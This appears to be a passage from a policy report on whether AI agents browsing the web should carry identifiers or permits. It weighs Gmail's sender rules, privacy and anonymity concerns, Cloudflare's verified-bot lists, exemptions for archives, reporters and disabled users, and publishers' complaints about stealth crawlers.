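Large mailbox providers set their own rules for senders without waiting for a law. In October 2023 Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Google explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that attackers could hide among bulk senders who had not set up their systems properly. From February 2024 bulk senders had to make unsubscribing easy and authenticate their mail by publishing records that let Gmail check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

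Google introduced the penalties gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says the company began stepping up enforcement in November 2025, temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks the rules. Honest businesses therefore had two years from the announcement to fix their systems before stricter enforcement began.

Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65 percent drop. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in the result, but the count is Google's. An earlier requirement that messages to Gmail carry some form of authentication cut unauthenticated mail by 75 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

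These numbers measure compliance rather than safety, because the count of unauthenticated mail falls both when a business repairs its settings and when a spammer authenticates a newly bought domain. Before the new rules, Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if the entire drop of 265 billion unauthenticated messages had been spam, it would have equalled only about 5 percent of that yearly total. Gmail still needs its filters, although authentication helps them by identifying senders more reliably.

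Judging by email, agent operators would quickly sign their traffic if a few large gatekeepers required it. Amazon, or a company that filters traffic for thousands of small sites, could demand signatures from any service whose agents make more than 5,000 visits a day. That threshold would easily cover Muse and Dots but exempt a person shopping at home. The gatekeeper could begin with warnings, then slow unsigned traffic, and only later refuse it.

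The threshold is harder to apply to agents that hide. An email includes a sending domain, even if it is false, so Gmail can check the domain and count the messages that use it. An undeclared agent looks like a person using a browser, and the gatekeeper may not know that 6,000 such visits come from the same service. It would first have to detect the agents, and it would make some mistakes. Email senders also wanted to reach Gmail's users and could expect delivery if they complied. An agent operator that signs its requests needs a similar assurance that the shop won't simply use the signature to block it.

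### A trial that would count harm

Neither precedent shows how identification alone affects fraud. The telephone figures reflect the combined effects of signing, disconnection and call blocking, and Google's figures count unauthenticated messages, not the people deceived by false ones.

A company that filters traffic could run a better test with agents. It could choose 1,000 hotels and shops that agreed to take part, and offer signed agents easier access at a random half of them. After six months it would compare false bookings, refunds, stolen accounts and server costs between the two halves, and count complaints from human customers who could not get in. If fraud fell only at the sites offering easier access, it might have moved to the others, so the company would also need figures from before the trial. If signing rose and fraud stayed the same everywhere, a legislature would have good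 reason to doubt that a compulsory identifier would reduce fraud.

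## What would permits cost in privacy, competition and open access?

Even if such a trial showed that identifiers reduce fraud, people who have never misused an agent would bear much of the burden. Civil-liberties groups made this argument in August 2026, when 18 of them asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill on stealth crawlers.

### The letter to Governor Hochul

In the parts of the letter that EFF published, the groups object that software could no longer visit the open web anonymously, because every crawler would have to reveal its identity and purpose. A publisher could also unmask an unidentified visitor "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". The groups predict that this would stifle the independent journalism the bill is meant to protect.

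Their main example is The Markup, a non-profit news site that investigated how Amazon ranks products. Its crawlers identified themselves to Amazon as ordinary Firefox browsers so that the reporters could see the search results a shopper would see. Amazon tended to put its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with higher ratings. ProPublica, another news organisation, used software that imitated a customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers away from cheaper alternatives. If the software had identified itself as automated, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it different results.

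New York's bill would not have stopped either investigation, because it protects only news sources. The federal bill threatens this kind of reporting more because it covers any website. It bans bots used with generative AI from posing as humans. That ban probably would not have applied to The Markup's crawlers, but it might apply to a reporter who repeated the investigation today with an AI agent.

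The complaint about unmasking applies more to New York's bill. Martinez and colleagues see some inherent judicial oversight in the subpoena procedure, but the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, so a judge would probably consider it only if somebody objected. The person behind the software could object only if told about it in time.

### Reading without giving a name

American law has long protected anonymous reading and writing. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a card to the post office before they could receive mail classed as communist propaganda. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A court might treat a company's agent differently from a person with a leaflet. But requiring people to register before they could use an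 agent to read a newspaper would resemble the card requirement in *Lamont*.

An identifier could also let sites build a record of what a person does. Suppose that in one month the woman in Chicago has her agent read about an illness, compare divorce lawyers and look up a political group's meetings. If the agent shows every site the same number, the sites can combine their records without knowing her name. Once the agent books a hotel room for her, the hotel can connect her name to those records.

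A company that filters traffic for many sites could do this without their help. Hogg and Hwang (2025) report in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* that roughly 20 percent of all websites use Cloudflare. If her agent visited 50 typical sites, Cloudflare would see the same number at about ten of them.

Part of this record already exists. When an agent runs in the cloud, its operator can see every page it opens, whether or not the law requires an identifier. A permit would reduce privacy further if it required operators to keep logs of those pages for years, because users could no longer choose an operator that deletes them sooner.

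### Pseudonyms and court orders

Pairwise numbers, which differ from site to site, would keep the hotel and the divorce lawyer from combining their records. But Cloudflare would also have to receive a different number for each site it protects. Otherwise, it could still follow the agent from one site to the next.

A custodian could hold the user's name. Under a stricter procedure than New York's, a publisher would have to show a judge evidence of a particular harm before learning the name. The user would get notice and could object anonymously, and the publisher could use the name only in that court case. Many American courts already require notice and some evidence before they unmask an anonymous critic in a defamation suit.

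Companies are moving both toward and away from identifying the people behind agents. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes signing keys as a pseudonymous form of identity. It reports that Amazon's AgentCore, which supplies cloud browsers for agents, plans to give each business customer a separate key, and says this doesn't identify individual users. But if a customer built an agent only for themselves, websites could use its key to track that person across the web. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the company is also experimenting with forwarding information about an agent's end user to the website. A hotel could then block one abusive ChatGPT user instead of all of them, but a newspaper might learn more about its readers. A law would have to limit what companies may pass on, because cryptography can't resolve this tradeoff.

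Thieves could also copy a custodian's records, and requiring a court order to see them protects nobody in a country whose courts do what the government wants. The safest course is not to collect names for activities that don't need them. An agent that only reads could carry a number that expires at midnight, which would let a site limit its visits that day without anyone having to record whose number it was.

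That would answer much of EFF's objection. EFF argues that news sites suffer from overaggressive crawling, not anonymity, and that technical limits can deal with it. This is a good argument against requiring names, since a server slows down no matter who sends the requests, but a weaker one against requiring identifiers. A limit on each address won't catch 5,000 Dots that use different addresses, whereas a limit on their operator would.

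### A $50,000 permit

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, because much of the work is the same for any number of users. Suppose a permit costs every operator $50,000 a year in audits, staff time and legal advice. Meta, with more than 3 million weekly users of Muse, would pay less than two cents per user. A start-up with 2,000 customers on a $20-a-month plan would pay $25 per customer, about a tenth of its revenue from them. With 100 customers, it would pay $500 per customer, more than twice that revenue.

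The $50,000 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate. NetChoice warns in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that New York's bill would hurt smaller firms and start-ups most, but gives no figures. NetChoice is a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, so it isn't a neutral source on what small companies need. Its reasoning is still plausible. The bill doesn't require that an operator knew it was accessing a protected news source, and it doesn't settle who must comply when an agent acts at a customer's direction. A small company may drop its product if it can't pay lawyers to work out what the bill requires, as a large company can.

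A legislature could reduce the cost by letting small companies rely on another company's permit. If Amazon held one for AgentCore's cloud browsers, a start-up that used them might only have to describe what its own agent does. But the start-up would then depend on Amazon, which also runs a shopping agent and might not want to support a better one.

Rewards for good behaviour create a similar problem. If the Lisbon hotel deters fraudsters by allowing a new agent service only two bookings a day, an honest newcomer's third customer that day would have to use another service, perhaps Muse. The hotel could accept a small deposit from newcomers in place of a track record and return it after some months without complaints. Unlike a $3 million bond, the deposit would only have to cover a few false bookings.

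### Who decides which agents count as verified

Private companies already decide which agents many websites trust. An operator that wants Cloudflare to treat its agent as a verified bot applies online. If Cloudflare declines the application, its dashboard shows "Rejected" without a reason, and the operator has to ask support staff for one. Cloudflare removes a service from its global list of approved bots if the service later breaks the validation rules.

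Those rules can unintentionally exclude small operators. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's traffic samples. A hobbyist's agent that checked ten apartment sites every hour would have failed the test because it would make only 240 visits a day, even though it put little load on the sites.

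Hogg and Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, object that one company can update such a list without public oversight. They ask what would happen to a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners, but they give no example of such abuse. They write that more than 82 percent of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be true if about 20 percent of websites use the company at all. They also write that Cloudflare has 82 percent of the market for this kind of protection, which is more plausible. Losing access to a fifth of all websites would still be enough to ruin a small agent company that Cloudflare rejected by mistake.

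In June 2026 EFF made a related complaint about Web Bot Auth, the IETF's work on signed requests. EFF supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but it argues that once websites can reliably identify every bot, they can also admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. This would exclude competitors, dissidents and researchers without money, even if their bots didn't overload sites.

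A public permit could be fairer than a company's own list of approved agents. California's DMV must approve any application that meets its requirements, and a manufacturer that loses its permit can ask for a hearing. Cloudflare doesn't have to approve every agent that meets its requirements or give developers a hearing. The concern about gatekeepers is therefore a reason to be careful with any list of approved agents, including those that companies keep without a permit law.

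### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's answer is to let others publish lists too. Its proposed registry is a plain file with one web address per line, each leading to an operator's public keys. Anyone can write such a file and host it or email it. For example, a group of university libraries could publish a list of research crawlers, and the hotel's software could accept signatures from crawlers on either that list or Cloudflare's. If the hotel stopped trusting one list, it could remove that list and keep the others.

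The weakness is that most hotels will keep whatever list their filtering company supplies and never look for another. Cloudflare, one such company, planned to publish one of the first registries itself. A list's reliability also depends on its editor, and a scraper could publish one that recommends its own agents.

A legislature could add equal-access duties for companies that filter traffic for more than, say, a tenth of all websites. Each would have to publish its criteria, give reasons when it rejects an agent, and apply the same criteria to its own agents and its partners'. These duties would bind only the filtering company, so a hotel that uses the service could still turn away any agent.

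Hogg and Hwang would rather improve robots.txt than keep lists of approved crawlers. Each site would state in a common format which uses it allows, and any crawler that obeyed would be welcome. This would be the easiest system for newcomers, since they would need nobody's approval. But it would depend on crawlers obeying, and many don't, although Hogg and Hwang suggest that the law might eventually support it.

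### Archivists, critics and people with disabilities

Some of the most useful bots are run by organizations with little money and no customers. The Internet Archive (2026), a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, joined the request for a veto of New York's bill even though AI companies' scrapers strain its servers. It points out that the bill would do nothing about that strain. An archive would also struggle to disclose every potential use of a page, because archivists can't know how historians will use it decades from now.

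Martinez and colleagues note that the bill covers individuals as well as businesses and has no express exemption for non-profits. A historian who saves news pages with a script on a laptop would therefore face the same maximum penalty as OpenAI. However, a script that opened only fifty pages would probably not do enough harm to break the law.

Identification could also help companies obstruct people who study them critically. EFF reports that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation on its platform, and demanded that they take down published research. EFF's Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks trackers, relies on software that finds trackers by visiting sites anonymously. A tracking company that recognised the software could hide its trackers during the visit.

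People with disabilities may depend on agents more than anyone. If a hotel's booking form doesn't work with a blind guest's screen reader, an agent can fill in the form for them. A hotel that refused all agents would also refuse this guest. A special label for assistive agents would let the guest book, but it would reveal the disability to every site, and scrapers would soon copy the label if nobody checked it.

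### Choosing an exemption

The usual reply to these cases is to exempt people who don't need regulating. A law could define them by their purpose, by how many visits their software makes, or by what the software does on a site. The table shows how each approach would apply to six visitors, with 5,000 visits a day as the limit for a small operator.

| Visitor | Exempt for a public-interest purpose? | Exempt below 5,000 visits a day? | Exempt if it only reads? |
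|---|---|---|---|
| Archive that saves news pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reporter testing a shop's search results | Yes, if officials accept it as journalism | Usually | Yes |
| Blind guest booking through an agent | Only after revealing the disability | Yes | No |
| Hobbyist watching apartment listings | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI company's training crawler | No | No | Yes |
| Person whose agent breaks into computers | No | Yes | No |

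An exemption for agents that only read would also cover crawlers that collect training data, and an exemption for people who run only a few agents would also cover someone with a single hacking agent. An exemption for good purposes would require an official to decide who is a journalist, and anyone scraping sites could claim to be doing research.

A combination works better. The law could exempt software that makes few visits and does only what a person with a browser could lawfully do. That would cover the reporter, the blind guest and the hobbyist without requiring them to identify themselves. It would not cover the archive, but an institution can give a name and contact address more easily than a private person can. The archive instead needs protection from arbitrary blocking, and a trusted registry of libraries might provide it.

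Any numerical limit encourages evasion. A scraper could split its work among 100 companies, each making 4,999 visits a day, and make 499,900 visits without exceeding the limit. The law would therefore have to count companies with the same owner together. It would also need a lower limit for very small sites, where 5,000 visits a day could exceed the number made by all human readers.

### An authority layer

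Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, and Chowdhury, a data scientist, argue that engineers are already building an "authority layer" for the internet, in pieces and without a common plan. By authority they mean the power to act for somebody, not a government office. The pieces include the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies find and talk to one another. The IETF has also received proposals for proving an agent's identity and its user's permission. Komaitis and Chowdhury think the design should centre on the people whom agents act for.

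The user could lose control even if each piece works perfectly. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that, if an errand passes through many agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". The airline might be able to name every company involved in the $372 ticket, yet each company could cite its terms and send the woman in Chicago to another with her complaint. Komaitis and Chowdhury want all the pieces to follow the same principle of verifiable human delegation.

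They also want people to be free to change agents. This matters more if websites reward agents with a good record. Suppose she has used a Dot for two years and hotels give it generous limits. If that record belongs to OpenAI, she will go back to a newcomer's limits when she switches to a rival. A rule protecting this freedom would let her take her saved permissions with her, and perhaps a certificate that her past bookings caused no complaints.

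Komaitis and Chowdhury want a clear link from every agent's action to the person or organisation that authorised it, which conflicts somewhat with EFF's defence of software that reveals neither. A court-controlled custodian could often satisfy both, because the link would exist but few people could trace it. It would not satisfy a reporter who fears the court. Komaitis and Chowdhury's essay also offers principles but no design, so it leaves open who would run the layer and how a user could enforce the principles against a company as large as Meta.

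### If websites can't tell agents from people

Leaving agents unidentified has drawbacks too. Publishers who supported New York's bill describe sites overwhelmed by anonymous software. The New York News Publishers Association's *First in the Nation Legislation* refers to millions of bot hits a day on local newspapers and broadcasters. Government Technology reports the news organisations' claim that more than half of the traffic at some news sites is not human. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* gives a lower figure for websites in general, reporting that scraping affects nearly 20 percent of traffic at the median organisation, almost double the 2022 level. The publishers were campaigning for a law and chose which sites to mention, but EFF, one of their opponents, also writes that site operators everywhere have seen a drastic increase in automated traffic and mostly attribute it to AI companies.

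Websites used to accept crawlers because search engines sent them readers, who saw advertisements. Tech Policy Press' *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House* argues that AI crawlers take the pages without sending back comparable numbers of readers. The publisher then pays to serve the pages and gets little in return.

Many sites have responded by shutting software out. In 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a button that blocks all AI bots. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default unless they paid, and it was preparing a system that would let site owners set a price while Cloudflare handled the payments. By July 2026, according to EFF, many sites were refusing automated visits to public pages from anyone who hadn't paid. Two months later, Amazon also blocked Muse, an agent that ran errands for shoppers.

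The evidence that sites are also closing to people is much weaker. Hogg and Hwang recall Cloudflare's 2024 warning that, without better tools, site owners would put up paywalls or leave the open web, but that was a forecast by a company selling the tools. Many newspapers also had paywalls long before AI agents existed, so a new paywall doesn't prove that bots caused it.

If sites did turn to logins, people could lose more anonymity than they would under an identifier for agents. On the site with 950,000 human visits, people would have to solve a puzzle on 9,500 visits with the detector, but would need an account for all 950,000 with a compulsory login. With a pseudonymous label for agents, people using ordinary browsers would not have to do anything, provided that enough agents carried the label for the site to tolerate those without it.

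Whether a label would keep a site open depends on why its owner wants to close it. An owner who worries about server costs can use the label to limit heavy visitors and admit everyone else. An owner who has lost advertising income has no reason to admit even light agent traffic, and can use the label to block agents or charge them, as EFF fears. Newspapers have both problems. In TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots*, a representative of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, complains of overloaded servers and of bots taking content. The hotel in Lisbon earns money whenever an agent books a room, so it would probably use a reliable label to let more agents in, while a newspaper that earns nothing from an agent's visit would be more likely to use the label to charge the operator.
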